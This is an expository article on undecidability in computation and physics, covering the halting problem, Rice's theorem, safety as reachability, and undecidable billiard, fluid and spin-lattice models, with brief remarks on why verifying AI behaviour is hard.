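# Undecidability in physical and dynamical systems, and what it means for verifying AI behaviour

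## Turing machines, the halting problem and Rice's theorem

In computability theory, a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every instance correctly. Logicians found the first such questions in the 1930s. Physicists and computer scientists have since found many more in mathematical models of particles, fluids and quantum fields, and in idealised neural networks. Undecidability matters for artificial intelligence because engineers would like to prove that an AI system never does some particular harmful thing, and questions of the form "does this ever happen?" are often undecidable.

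The usual way to prove a physical question undecidable is to build a computer inside the physical model. Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Undecidability in Physics* that if no general algorithm can answer a question about the computer, none can answer the corresponding question about the model. They add that undecidability is a property of the mathematical model, not of the object it describes, so an experimenter may be able to measure a quantity that no algorithm can compute from the model. These results require a precise definition of "algorithm".

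### Turing machines

The standard definition comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began with a person calculating on squared paper, who can take in only a few symbols at a time and has only finitely many states of mind. A Turing machine keeps just that much. It has

- a tape of squares, endless in both directions, where each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet Σ;
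- a head, which sits over one square;
- a finite set Q of internal states, including a start state and a halting state;
- a fixed table δ: Q × Σ → Σ × Q × {L, R}.

At each step, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves one square left or right, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. The machine stops if it enters the halting state, and its output is whatever is then on the tape. The tape contents, head position and state together make up a configuration. A Turing machine is therefore a simple dynamical system, a rule that takes each configuration to the next.

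According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do anything that a person can do by following a mechanical procedure. Nobody has proved this, because it relates an informal idea to a formal one, but nearly all mathematicians and computer scientists accept it. "Algorithm", "program" and "Turing machine" are therefore interchangeable below.

Turing also showed how to write any machine's table as a string of letters, and the string as a whole number, so that one machine can take another's description as input. He then wrote out the table of a universal machine, which reproduces the computation of any machine whose description is on its tape. More generally, a system is universal if it can simulate every Turing machine, given a suitable choice of starting state or parameters.

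### The halting problem

A problem is decidable if some algorithm stops on every instance with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops and confirms every "yes" instance but may run forever on a "no". The standard example of a problem that is semi-decidable but undecidable is the halting problem, which asks whether a program p eventually stops when run on an input x. If p stops, running it on x will confirm this, but if p has not stopped after a million steps, it may still stop later or it may run forever.

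The proof that no algorithm decides the problem takes three steps.

1. Suppose a program H(p, x) always stops and correctly reports whether p halts on x.
2. Use H to write a program D. Given a program p, D computes H(p, p). If the report is "halts", D goes into an endless loop; if the report is "does not halt", D stops.
3. Run D on its own code. D halts on D exactly when H reports that it does not. H is wrong about this case, so H cannot exist.

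This kind of argument is called diagonalisation. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program used as input, D is built to differ from each row at its diagonal entry, so D cannot be any of the rows. But D is a program, so it must have a row, which is a contradiction.

Turing's 1936 paper proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. Textbooks usually credit the paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the word "halt" in it. Turing's machines are meant to run forever, printing the digits of a real number. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument for the halting problem in 1952, and Martin Davis coined the problem's name in 1958. Turing's theorem is arguably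 more useful for questions of safety. If 0 stands for an output that must never appear, the theorem implies that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever produce it.

The printing problem is nearly the same as the halting problem, and a reduction, which is a computable translation of one problem into another, makes the connection exact. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x, prints a substitute symbol wherever p would have printed 0, and then prints 0 if p halts. The new program prints 0 exactly when p halts on x, so an algorithm for the printing problem would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A proof of this kind must translate the problem already proved undecidable into the new one. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) surveys examples from across mathematics, and every undecidable problem in it traces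 back to the halting problem through reductions.

Some programs that run forever are easy to recognise. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a machine stuck in a repeating loop can be detected because the same configuration occurs twice. The hard cases are programs that neither stop nor repeat, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved that undecidability extends beyond halting to a very large family of program properties. A program computes a partial function, which has a value only for inputs on which the program halts. Let S be any set of computable partial functions that contains at least one of them but not all. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes belongs to S. Membership in S is a semantic property because it depends on what the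 program computes and not on how it is written, and it is non-trivial because some computable partial functions belong to S and others do not.

The proof is again a reduction from halting. Suppose an algorithm R decides membership in S. Assume that the function with no values, which a program that always loops computes, lies outside S; if it lies inside, the same argument works for the complement of S. Let s be a program whose function is in S. Given a program p and input x, we can construct a program t that, on any input n, runs p on x, discards the result, then runs s on n and returns its output. If p halts on x, then t computes the same function as s, which is in S. If p does not halt on x, then t never reaches s and computes the function with no values, which is not in S. Applying R to the code of t would therefore settle whether p halts on x, without running t.

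The original version of the theorem, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), concerns sets of numbers that a program can list. It shows, more clearly than the modern statement, that undecidability remains even when every program gives an output on every input, so long as the question is about the whole set of outputs. For example, given a program p and an input x, let f(n) be 0 if p halts on x within n steps, and 1 otherwise. Anyone can compute f(n) for any n in a known amount of time, but deciding whether 0 is ever an output is the halting problem for p and x. Knowing that a system always answers therefore does not help decide whether it ever gives a forbidden answer. Rice also noted a limit to the result: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

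People who invoke Rice's theorem often miss its limits. It does not apply to structural properties, such as how many states a machine has or whether a program contains a loop, most of which can be decided by reading the code. Nor does it apply to properties of a run rather than of the function computed. Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem*, a course reading, gives the example of a machine that at some point writes a 0 on its tape. Two machines can compute the same function even if one writes a 0 and later erases it while the other never writes one, so this is not a property of the function. It is still undecidable, by the direct reduction from halting used above for printing. Other properties of a run are easy to decide. For example, we can find out whether a machine is still going after 1,000 steps on a blank tape by running it for 1,000 steps. The path of a physical system, or the sequence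 of actions an AI agent takes, is more like a run than a function, so proving that a question about it is undecidable usually requires a separate reduction, not just a citation of Rice's theorem.

Programmers meet these limits daily. Java does not allow a program to read a variable that has no value yet, and an exact check for this would solve the halting problem. The compiler therefore uses a stricter check. In an example from Grinnell College, it rejects a program that sets the variable inside a branch whose condition is always true, because it does not detect that the branch will always run. Such a check is called sound because it never passes an unsafe program, but it is incomplete because it rejects some safe ones. When a property is undecidable, no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete.

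### Safety as reachability

Leslie Lamport gave "safety" its technical meaning in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which defined a safety property as one which states "that something will not happen" and a liveness property as one which states that something must happen. In Lamport's example program, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them while another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer stays between 0 and b. Lamport proved this for the program, which can run forever.

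Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that no continuation can turn into an execution in P. A violation therefore happens at a definite moment. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into an execution in P. "The program never halts" is a safety property, and "the program halts" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

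Checking safety is a reachability problem: a system is safe if no run from a starting state ever enters a bad state. Some safety rules depend on the past, such as a rule that a server must handle requests in the order they arrived. Adding a log of the run to the state turns these into reachability problems too, provided a program can recognise a violation from the log. If the bad states of a Turing machine are the configurations in which it has halted, reachability is the halting problem. Reachability is therefore undecidable for any class of systems into which one can computably translate arbitrary Turing machines.

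If a system is unsafe, running it will eventually reveal a violation, but a billion steps without one don't rule out a violation on the next step. The search works even with an endless list of starting states, because in round N the tester can run each of the first N cases for N steps. Unsafety is therefore semi-decidable for systems whose steps a computer can follow, but safety in general is not. If it were, one could run the procedure that confirms safety alongside the search for a violation, and one of them would always finish, which would decide an undecidable problem.

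Liveness properties can be strictly harder to decide than halting. Turing's central problem in 1936 was whether a machine prints digits forever, which no finite run can settle either way. Hamkins and Nenu explain that even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question could not decide this problem.

### Single instances and unprovable truths

A problem can be undecidable in this sense only if it has infinitely many instances. Whether one program halts on one input is a single yes-or-no question, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. As Poonen notes, nobody need know which. The same reasoning applies to any finite list of questions, because an algorithm can print the answers from a table. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues make the corresponding point about physics, where the infinity may lie in the number of instances,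 the number of particles or the precision of a measurement. A single fixed system can provide infinitely many instances if it has infinitely many possible starting states. For example, the halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed universal machine when only its input varies.

Logicians also use "undecidable" for a single statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute, though "independent" is the clearer word. Undecidability in the algorithmic sense implies that independent statements exist. Poonen's argument for this applies to any axioms that a program can list, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, provided that whatever they prove about programs is true. If the axioms proved or refuted the statement "p never halts" for every program p, a computer could decide halting by listing all the theorems until it reached the statement or its negation. So the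 axioms leave at least one of these statements open. They must leave infinitely many open, because an algorithm could store the answers to a finite number of exceptions.

Every statement of the form "p never halts" that the axioms leave open is true, because if p did halt, a record of its finite run would prove that it does. So some systems never reach a bad state, yet the chosen axioms cannot prove them safe. Stronger axioms may prove a given case, but they leave other cases open.

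Examples can be quite small. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe a machine that lists the theorems of ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this either. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson wrote out a machine with 7,910 states whose running forever is beyond ZFC. According to a table in the bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence*, their machine relies on a result of Harvey Friedman that has no published proof, and Stefan O'Rear had a machine of 748 states the same month. By 21 October 2026 the record in the bbchallenge wiki stood at 215 states, in a machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov that comes with a computer-checked verification. (The table is for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.)

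### Undecidable and intractable problems

A decidable problem may still be impractical to solve. Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how the time or memory they need grows with input length, and five of these classes come up repeatedly in work on verification.

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the input length. |
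| NP | Each "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |
| NEXP | Each "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. |
| EXPSPACE | An algorithm solves them with an exponential amount of memory. |

Each class contains the ones above it. Whether P equals NP is still open, but P is provably smaller than NEXP, and PSPACE is provably smaller than EXPSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. Because P is smaller than NEXP, an NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

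A problem is intractable if it is decidable but the time or memory needed to solve it grows too fast to be practical in the worst case. Particular instances can still be easy, and a faster computer can solve slightly larger ones. If a problem is undecidable, no algorithm solves every instance, even with unlimited time and memory. Reachability in a deterministic system with finitely many states is decidable, because a run must either reach a bad state or repeat an earlier state. But a system with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a check that visits them one by one will not finish in practice.

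## How a simple physical system can carry out any computation

Some very simple systems, including a row of black and white cells and a single ball bouncing between fixed walls, can simulate every Turing machine, so reachability is undecidable for them. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram gave a general reason to expect this. He pointed out that physical theories describe processes as computations on initial data, and that computers are themselves physical systems. But proving that a particular model can simulate every Turing machine requires building the machine out of what that model supplies.

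### Embedding a machine in a dynamical system

A dynamical system in discrete time is a set X of states with a rule F that takes each state to the next. Let Δ be the corresponding rule for the configurations of a Turing machine. An embedding of the machine in the system has three parts:

- an encoding Φ, which assigns a state Φ(s) in X to each configuration s, and never the same state to two configurations;
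- dynamics that match the machine step for step, so that F(Φ(s)) = Φ(Δ(s)) for every s;
- a region H of X that contains the states for halted configurations and none of the other encoded states.

Miranda and Ramos (2025) use a definition of this kind in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*. For systems that move continuously, such as a ball in flight, they let steps take different lengths of time, provided that an algorithm can compute those times.

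If the machine is universal, no algorithm can decide, for every encoded starting state, whether the path from it enters H. Applying the matching condition n times gives Fⁿ(Φ(s)) = Φ(Δⁿ(s)), so the path that starts at Φ(s) enters H exactly when the machine halts from s. If such an algorithm existed, we could find out whether any program p halts on an input x by writing p and x on the machine's tape, computing the encoded state and running the algorithm on it. That would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

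### Moore's generalised shifts

In 1990 Cristopher Moore, then a graduate student at Cornell University, showed how to embed a universal machine in the motion of a single particle. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, began with two-way infinite sequences of symbols, with a point to mark the centre:

a = … a₋₂ a₋₁ . a₀ a₁ a₂ …

The ordinary shift map σ moves every symbol one place to the left. A generalised shift first overwrites a few symbols near the point and then shifts the whole sequence, and both the new symbols and the size of the shift depend only on a few symbols near the point. As a formula, the rule is

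a → σ^F(a) ( a ⊕ G(a) ),

where G(a) is the block of new symbols, ⊕ stands for overwriting, and F(a) is the number of places to shift, positive for left and negative for right. Moore's example uses two symbols and looks at three cells, so it has eight cases.

| Symbols around the point | Overwrite with | Then shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.11 | right |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | left |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | left |
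| 0.11 | 0.00 | right |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | left |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | right |
| 1.10 | 0.11 | left |
| 1.11 | 0.01 | right |

For example, in the sequence …0001.1000…, the symbols around the point are 1.10. The rule overwrites them with 0.11 and shifts the sequence left, which restores the original sequence. The sequence …00010.10100… takes seven steps to return to itself. Moore's simulations from random starting sequences show irregular behaviour, in which patterns like these appear for a while and then break up.

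To turn a Turing machine into a generalised shift, we write its internal state s into the tape, just before the symbol t₀ under the head: … t₋₂ t₋₁ . s t₀ t₁ …. Suppose the machine must now write t′, enter state s′ and move right. The generalised shift replaces s t₀ with t′ s′ and shifts one place left, which gives the machine's next configuration, … t₋₁ t′ . s′ t₁ …. For a move to the left, it replaces t₋₁ . s t₀ with s′ . t₋₁ t′ and shifts one place right. Three cells are therefore enough to reproduce any step of any Turing machine, if the alphabet includes a symbol for each internal state.

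Each sequence can also be represented as a position in a square. The symbols to the right of the point are the digits of one coordinate, and the symbols to the left, read outwards from the point, are the digits of the other. The three symbols nearest the point determine which of eight blocks the position lies in. Overwriting those symbols carries one block onto another, while a shift stretches the block in one direction and squeezes it in the other, so the whole rule is a piecewise linear map of the square. Moore uses only the points of a Cantor set, which leaves gaps between the blocks where the pieces of the map can be joined smoothly.

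The last step is to make a particle perform this map. The particle travels upwards at unit speed through a horizontal plane, crossing it at a point in the square. Above the plane, each block has its own set of parabolic mirrors, arranged in pairs with a common focus, which widen or narrow the beam of possible paths. Other mirrors send the particle round to approach the plane from below. Each crossing is one step of the generalised shift, and the particle enters a certain block if and only if the machine halts. Moore's construction needs only finitely many mirrors, and replacing them with steep slopes in potential energy makes the particle move in a smooth three-dimensional potential. Moore called such systems "somewhat contrived", but thought it plausible that the motion of three bodies under gravity is similarly complex.

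Whether a given starting point ever enters the halting block is therefore undecidable. Several other questions about the long run are undecidable too:

- No algorithm can test whether a point belongs to the block's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points whose paths eventually reach it.
- No algorithm can decide whether a given point is periodic, meaning that its path returns to where it began.
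- Long-run averages, such as the rate at which particles escape or nearby paths separate, are uncomputable, and even whether the map is chaotic is undecidable.

Moore also used Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every generalised shift, whether the set of starting tapes that lead to halting is empty, infinite or dense. The theorem applies because the set of inputs on which a machine halts depends only on the function it computes.

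### Undecidability and chaos

Chaotic systems are hard to predict for a different reason. The ordinary shift map is a standard model of chaos, and a version of it occurs in damped pendulums and many other physical systems. Symbols far to the right of the point record fine details of the starting position, and each shift moves them closer to the point. A tiny error in the starting position therefore grows exponentially, and predicting t steps ahead takes about t digits of the starting state. Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* describes chaotic motion as recovering the randomness of the initial value bit by bit.

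Chaos limits prediction, though, only for someone who doesn't fully know the starting state. As Moore points out, someone who knows those digits has almost nothing left to work out. The i-th symbol after t steps is the (i + t)-th symbol now, and the periodic points are easy to list because they are the repeating sequences.

Complete knowledge of a generalised shift that runs a universal machine is not enough, in general, to predict its long-term behaviour, even when the starting point has rational coordinates and can be written down in full. No general formula gives the state at step t without working through the earlier steps. Moore connects this with what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, meaning that the only way to learn what a system will do is to simulate each step.

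In Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025), the mathematician Eva Miranda calls undecidability a "next-level chaotic thing". The phrase fits in that even perfect information does not make an undecidable system predictable, but such a system need not be more chaotic than an ordinary chaotic one. In Moore's eight-case example, shifts to the left and right partly cancel. After t steps, the distance between neighbouring points has grown by a factor of about 2^S, where S is the net amount of shifting. In simulations S grew only like the square root of t, whereas under the ordinary shift it grows like t.

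### Cellular automata and billiard-ball logic

The universal systems known before Moore's had many interacting parts. Cellular automata, for example, are grids of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. In John Conway's Game of Life (1970), a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can act as signals, and a finite pattern of live cells can hold both a program and its data. The grid must be unlimited, and Conway invented the rule rather than taking it from physics.

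Rule 110 is simpler still, with cells in a single row. A cell is 1 at the next step unless it and its two neighbours now read 111, 100 or 000. According to Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal. The proof, which appeared in 2004, shows that Rule 110 can imitate a string-rewriting system called a cyclic tag system, which can in turn imitate a Turing machine. The starting row is more elaborate than the rule, with repeating patterns that extend endlessly on both sides of the data.

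If a rule this simple is universal, universality may be common. Wolfram writes on his website, Wolfram Science, that he suspects undecidability affects almost any non-trivial question about almost any system whose behaviour looks complex. This is a conjecture, as the theorems cover only particular systems and each needed its own construction.

In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli proposed a model of computation based on mechanics rather than invented rules. Hard balls move without friction and bounce elastically off one another and off the walls of a container. A ball at a given place and time stands for a 1, and its absence for a 0. With suitably arranged walls, the balls can carry out any Boolean circuit, which is a network of simple logic gates. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) describes the model in detail. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues note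 that the same mechanics underlies the standard atomic model of an ideal gas. But the balls in a gas do not start in exactly the right places for a computation. Each circuit has a fixed number of gates, so a computation of unlimited length needs an unlimited supply of balls.

Moore replaced the many balls with a single particle, but this requires unlimited precision because the information that a cellular automaton spreads over a grid is stored in ever finer digits of the particle's position. Moore also explains that a cellular automaton would not have worked as the starting point because it changes symbols everywhere at once, including those that stand for the finest digits, so the corresponding map of the Cantor set is continuous but nowhere differentiable. A generalised shift changes only a few symbols near the point and moves the rest, which allows the motion to be smooth.

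### Fluids that compute

In 2021 Robert Cardona, Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas embedded a universal machine in an ideal fluid, which has no viscosity and obeys the Euler equations. Their fluid fills a 3-sphere, the three-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball. The flow is steady, so the velocity at each place never changes, and the computation happens in the path of an object carried by the current. Miranda illustrated this for Quanta Magazine with a rubber duck. The duck's position on a disc that cuts across the current encodes the machine's configuration, much as in Moore's square, and the machine has advanced each time the duck returns to the disc. The machine halts if and only if the duck reaches a certain region. The geometry is artificial, because they chose how to measure distances on the sphere so that the flow they wanted would satisfy the equations.

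Real fluids are viscous and obey the Navier–Stokes equations. For a steady flow with velocity field X, pressure p and viscosity ν, these are

∇_X X − νΔX = −∇p, div X = 0.

Here ∇_X X is the change in a particle's velocity as it moves with the flow, and νΔX is the effect of viscosity. In July 2025, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, in *Turing Complete Navier-Stokes Steady States via Cosymplectic Geometry*, found universal flows that satisfy these equations for every value of ν. They use harmonic fields, for which ΔX = 0, so the viscous term vanishes and viscosity does not obstruct the computation. For a harmonic field, ∇_X X also equals the gradient of ½|X|², which a pressure of −½|X|² plus a constant balances exactly.

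The construction works only on spaces that allow a harmonic field with no still points, which include the three-dimensional torus but not the 3-sphere. Dyhr and colleagues place the disc and its return map inside a solid ring, then change how distance is measured inside the ring until the flow becomes harmonic. They state that this change is generally not small, so the theorem does not apply to water in an ordinary tank. Part of the motivation was Terence Tao's suggestion that a fluid able to compute might be programmed to concentrate its energy without limit, which would show that the equations can break down. A steady flow cannot concentrate its energy in this way, so these examples do not by themselves carry out Tao's plan.

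### One ball on a flat table

Moore's particle moves in three dimensions, and later planar constructions relied on moving walls or on information stored in the ball's speed. In December 2025 Miranda and Ramos showed that one ball on a flat, bounded table with fixed walls is enough. They write the tape as a number between 0 and 1 in base three, using only the digits 0 and 2 and alternating between the right and left halves of the tape:

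x = 2 ( t₀/3 + t₋₁/3² + t₁/3³ + t₋₂/3⁴ + … ).

To record the head's position k, the construction shrinks this interval to length 3^−(1+|k|) and places it inside a larger one, so that intervals for different positions don't overlap. Each internal state of the machine corresponds to a line segment on the billiard table, and the point where the ball crosses that segment encodes the tape and the head position. Corridors between the segments represent the machine's transition rules.

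A pair of parabolic walls with a common focus can move the head by multiplying or dividing the ball's coordinate x by three and adding a constant. Reading is harder because the symbol under the head may be many digits into the expansion of x. Miranda and Ramos use a wall made of many short straight pieces, which slope one way above positions where the symbol is 0 and the other way where it is 1, so the ball's direction after the bounce depends on the symbol. The machine writes by changing the angle slightly, which displaces the ball just enough to change the digit.

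The table has finitely many corridors, and its boundary is smooth except at finitely many points, but the walls for reading and writing oscillate infinitely often. When the head is at k ≥ 0, the wall needs 4ᵏ pieces per symbol, each 3^−(3k+2) wide. If the basic interval were a metre long and the head had moved only ten squares to the right, the wall would need over a million pieces per symbol, each narrower than a proton.

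The corridors must also merge wherever two transitions lead to the same internal state, and they can do so only if the machine is reversible, meaning that no two configurations have the same successor. Otherwise two balls arriving on different paths would have to leave on the same path, which is impossible because a billiard path run backwards cannot split in two. This restriction does not limit what can be computed, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a reversible machine can carry out any computation.

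Reversibility also makes it undecidable whether the ball's path is periodic, because the path is periodic exactly when the machine halts. If the machine halts, the ball strikes the final wall at a right angle and retraces its path to the starting wall, which it also meets at a right angle, so the motion repeats forever. If the machine does not halt, the motion never repeats. A reversible machine can enter a loop only if its starting configuration belongs to the loop, and Miranda and Ramos arrange the transition table so that nothing leads back to the initial state.

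They suggest that the result matters for more realistic mechanics, because billiards are limits of systems in which steep but smooth forces replace the walls. That limit holds over finite times and excludes paths that graze a wall. But halting concerns unlimited time, so undecidability for the billiard does not automatically carry over to the smooth system. They describe their link to planets and other bodies in near-collision as an analogy.

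### When does a system count as computing?

Almost anything could count as a computer if there is enough freedom in choosing the encoding. Wolpert and Korbel observe that the same physical system can often count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer translates its states into symbols. This freedom can undermine an undecidability proof, because the translation may perform the computation that the proof attributes to the system's dynamics.

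Miranda and Ramos give two examples of this. In the first, a designer somehow knows, for every input, whether a machine halts, and arranges the walls of a billiard table to send the ball to one region if it does and to another if it doesn't. The ball then reaches the first region exactly when the machine halts, although its motion computes nothing. The second example satisfies the matching condition F(Φ(s)) = Φ(Δ(s)) in full. It encodes each configuration s as the list of its entire future, (s, Δ(s), Δ²(s), …), and the dynamics delete the first entry at each step. Producing the encoding already requires running the machine, so the system only moves along a list of precomputed results.

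This encoding is computable in the usual sense for infinite objects, because an algorithm can approximate the list to any precision by computing enough of its first entries. Miranda and Ramos therefore set a stricter requirement: an algorithm must output the exact coordinates of each encoded state in finite time. Their billiard meets it because a tape with finitely many 1s gives a rational starting point.

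Deleting the first entry of a list is the ordinary shift, so the list example also qualifies the contrast with chaos. A starting sequence may be the output of a program that never stops, such as one that prints 0 for each step a machine keeps running and 1 once it halts. If such sequences are allowed, it is undecidable whether a 1 ever reaches the point, even for the ordinary shift. Moore's claim that the shift is easy to predict holds for starting sequences with simple finite descriptions, such as repeating sequences.

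Wolpert and Korbel propose a general definition. A physical system with evolution f emulates a machine with evolution g if each machine state y corresponds to a set φ(y) of physical states, different machine states have sets that do not overlap, and

f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))

for all times t and t′. In words, if the physical system starts anywhere in the set for y, then at each later time it lies in the set for whatever y has become. To keep computation out of the translation, they suggest limiting the resources available for encoding and decoding, for instance to polynomial time. This is also a practical condition, since nobody could use a computer whose input took longer to prepare than the answer took to work out by hand. They acknowledge that the limit may be too strict when the machine itself is more powerful than polynomial time, and offer a looser version for such cases. Neither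 version singles out one computation as the one a system really performs. Their question is instead which set of machines a given system emulates.

Wolpert and Korbel hold that, by this standard, fluid computers do not strictly emulate Turing machines. The common definition in the fluid-computer literature requires only that each input have a computable starting point and a computable region, and that the path from the point meet the region if and only if the machine halts. It does not require the fluid's states to correspond to the machine's intermediate configurations, or the flow to reveal the output. To find the output, one would have to build each possible answer into a separate run and use a second system to watch the infinitely many runs in a staggered fashion.

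Newer definitions address much of this criticism. Dyhr and colleagues assign a separate region to each possible output, so the region a single path enters identifies the output, and Miranda and Ramos require their billiard to match every step of the computation. The 2021 Euler flow also does more than the looser definition requires, because it contains a generalised shift that follows the machine step by step. The undecidability of reachability does not depend on this dispute, because the proof needs only a system with a computable description and an algorithm that turns each program and input into a starting point and a region.

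## Large-scale properties that no algorithm can compute

The undecidable questions about billiards and fluids concern whether a single path ever enters a certain region. Physicists more often ask about bulk properties, such as how strongly a material is magnetised, which are averages over a huge number of particles. A machine that halts somewhere inside an infinite material changes only a few particles, which does not change an average over infinitely many. A proof that a bulk property is undecidable therefore has to amplify the result of the computation until it affects a fixed share of the material.

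### Magnets that compute

In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued, in an essay called "More Is Different", that large systems can have properties that do not follow from the laws governing their parts. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, tried to prove a version of this claim for the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. In this model, a spin with two possible states, 0 and 1, sits at each point of a square grid. The energy of a configuration is

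H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x,

where s_x is the state of the spin at x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins x and y, and M_x is the external field at x. The configurations with the lowest energy are the ground states. The lattice is periodic if the same block of interactions repeats across it, so that a short list of numbers describes the interactions of an infinite lattice.

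The construction starts with small blocks of spins whose ground states compute logic functions. For example, two spins with energy 2s₁s₂ − s₁ − s₂ have energy −1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. In a ground state, s₂ is therefore always the opposite of s₁, which makes the pair a NOT gate. In general, a block for a function f has input spins along one edge and output spins along the opposite edge, and it must meet two conditions:

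- for every possible input, some ground state has that input;
- in every ground state, the output is f of the input.

If an external field fixes the input spins, the block reaches its lowest energy only when its output is correct. Gu and colleagues describe blocks for wires, NAND gates, XOR gates, and FANOUT gates, which copy a bit. Three XOR gates can swap two bits, so signals can cross in a flat lattice. Together these blocks can compute any Boolean function.

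The blocks can also simulate a one-dimensional cellular automaton. One layer of blocks takes a row of cells, copies each cell to its neighbours, applies the update rule and passes the new row to the next layer. Each layer of the lattice represents one time step, so a ground state contains the automaton's entire history. An external field along the first row sets the starting cells. If the automaton is universal, the same periodic block can run any program, and only the field along the first row differs between programs.

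### From the program to the magnetisation

Gu and colleagues connect the program to a bulk quantity, the automaton's "prosperity", which is the proportion of cells in state 1 averaged over all time steps. In the Game of Life and many other universal automata, the result of a computation affects how many gliders appear, and gliders can set off growth that never stops, so the prosperity can depend on the result.

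For example, an automaton can be designed so that when the encoded machine halts, it releases a signal that spreads one cell per step in both directions and permanently turns every cell it reaches to 1. The signal fills a widening wedge of the lattice. However late the machine halts, the wedge's share of a square lattice approaches three-quarters as the lattice grows. If the machine never halts, there is no wedge, and an encoding that uses few 1s can keep the prosperity below a quarter.

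The magnetisation is the proportion of all spins in state 1, and it can differ from the prosperity because most of the spins belong to gates and wires. Gu and colleagues therefore replace the FANOUT blocks with "magnifier" blocks. A magnifier still copies its input bit, but it also contains many extra spins that all match this bit in the ground state. If magnifiers make up 99% of the lattice, the magnetisation is within 0.01 of the prosperity. In the wedge example, if we could calculate the magnetisation to within 0.1, we could tell whether the machine halts, so no algorithm can do this for every boundary field.

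The same method works for many other bulk properties. Gu and colleagues divide the lattice into blocks of a fixed size and let A be the average, over all blocks, of a non-constant function f of the spins in a block. They call P an averaging macroscopic property if, for some choice of block size and f, each value of P rules out some interval of values for A. They can then design a magnifier that makes A, and therefore P, depend on the prosperity. Their examples include correlations between spins a fixed distance apart and the number of ground states. They also argue that the correlation length, which measures how quickly correlations fade with distance, is undecidable, because knowing it would reveal whether the automaton eventually has no living cells. They expect the results to extend to temperatures above absolute zero but do not prove this.

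### Rice's theorem for physical systems

Gu and colleagues generalise the argument into what they call "Rice's theorem for physical systems". Suppose each member of a universal family of systems encodes a run of a Turing machine T on an input x, and a property P assigns a number to each configuration. If knowing P gives some information about the output T(x), then no algorithm computes P for every member of the family. P needs to depend on the output in only one of the ways to encode T, of which there may be infinitely many, because an algorithm for P would have to work for that encoding too.

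Unlike Rice's original theorem, this version requires a separate argument that the property depends on the output. The property must also give information that no algorithm could compute, which excludes facts about a fixed number of steps.

Some bulk properties of these lattices do not meet the condition. Every block can reach its minimum energy whatever its input, so the lowest energy of the whole lattice is the sum of the blocks' minimum energies. The lowest energy per spin is therefore easy to calculate, even though no algorithm can calculate the magnetisation for every boundary field.

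### The spectral gap

The Ising construction encodes the program in the field along the edge. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) encode it in the interactions of a quantum material instead. The Hamiltonian of a quantum system is a matrix whose eigenvalues are the energies the system can have. The spectral gap is the difference λ₁ − λ₀ between the two lowest eigenvalues, the energy needed to lift the system out of its ground state. Physicists care about the gap because quantum phase transitions occur where it vanishes.

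The theorem concerns an L × L grid of particles, each with d possible states. Every pair of neighbours in a row interacts in the same way, and so does every pair of neighbours in a column. Cubitt and colleagues use strict definitions:

- The system is gapped if, for all sufficiently large L, it has a unique ground state and the gap is at least some constant γ > 0.
- The system is gapless if, as L grows, the energy levels just above λ₀ fill an interval of some fixed width.

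Some systems are neither, but every system in the construction is one or the other. The problem is therefore undecidable even without borderline cases.

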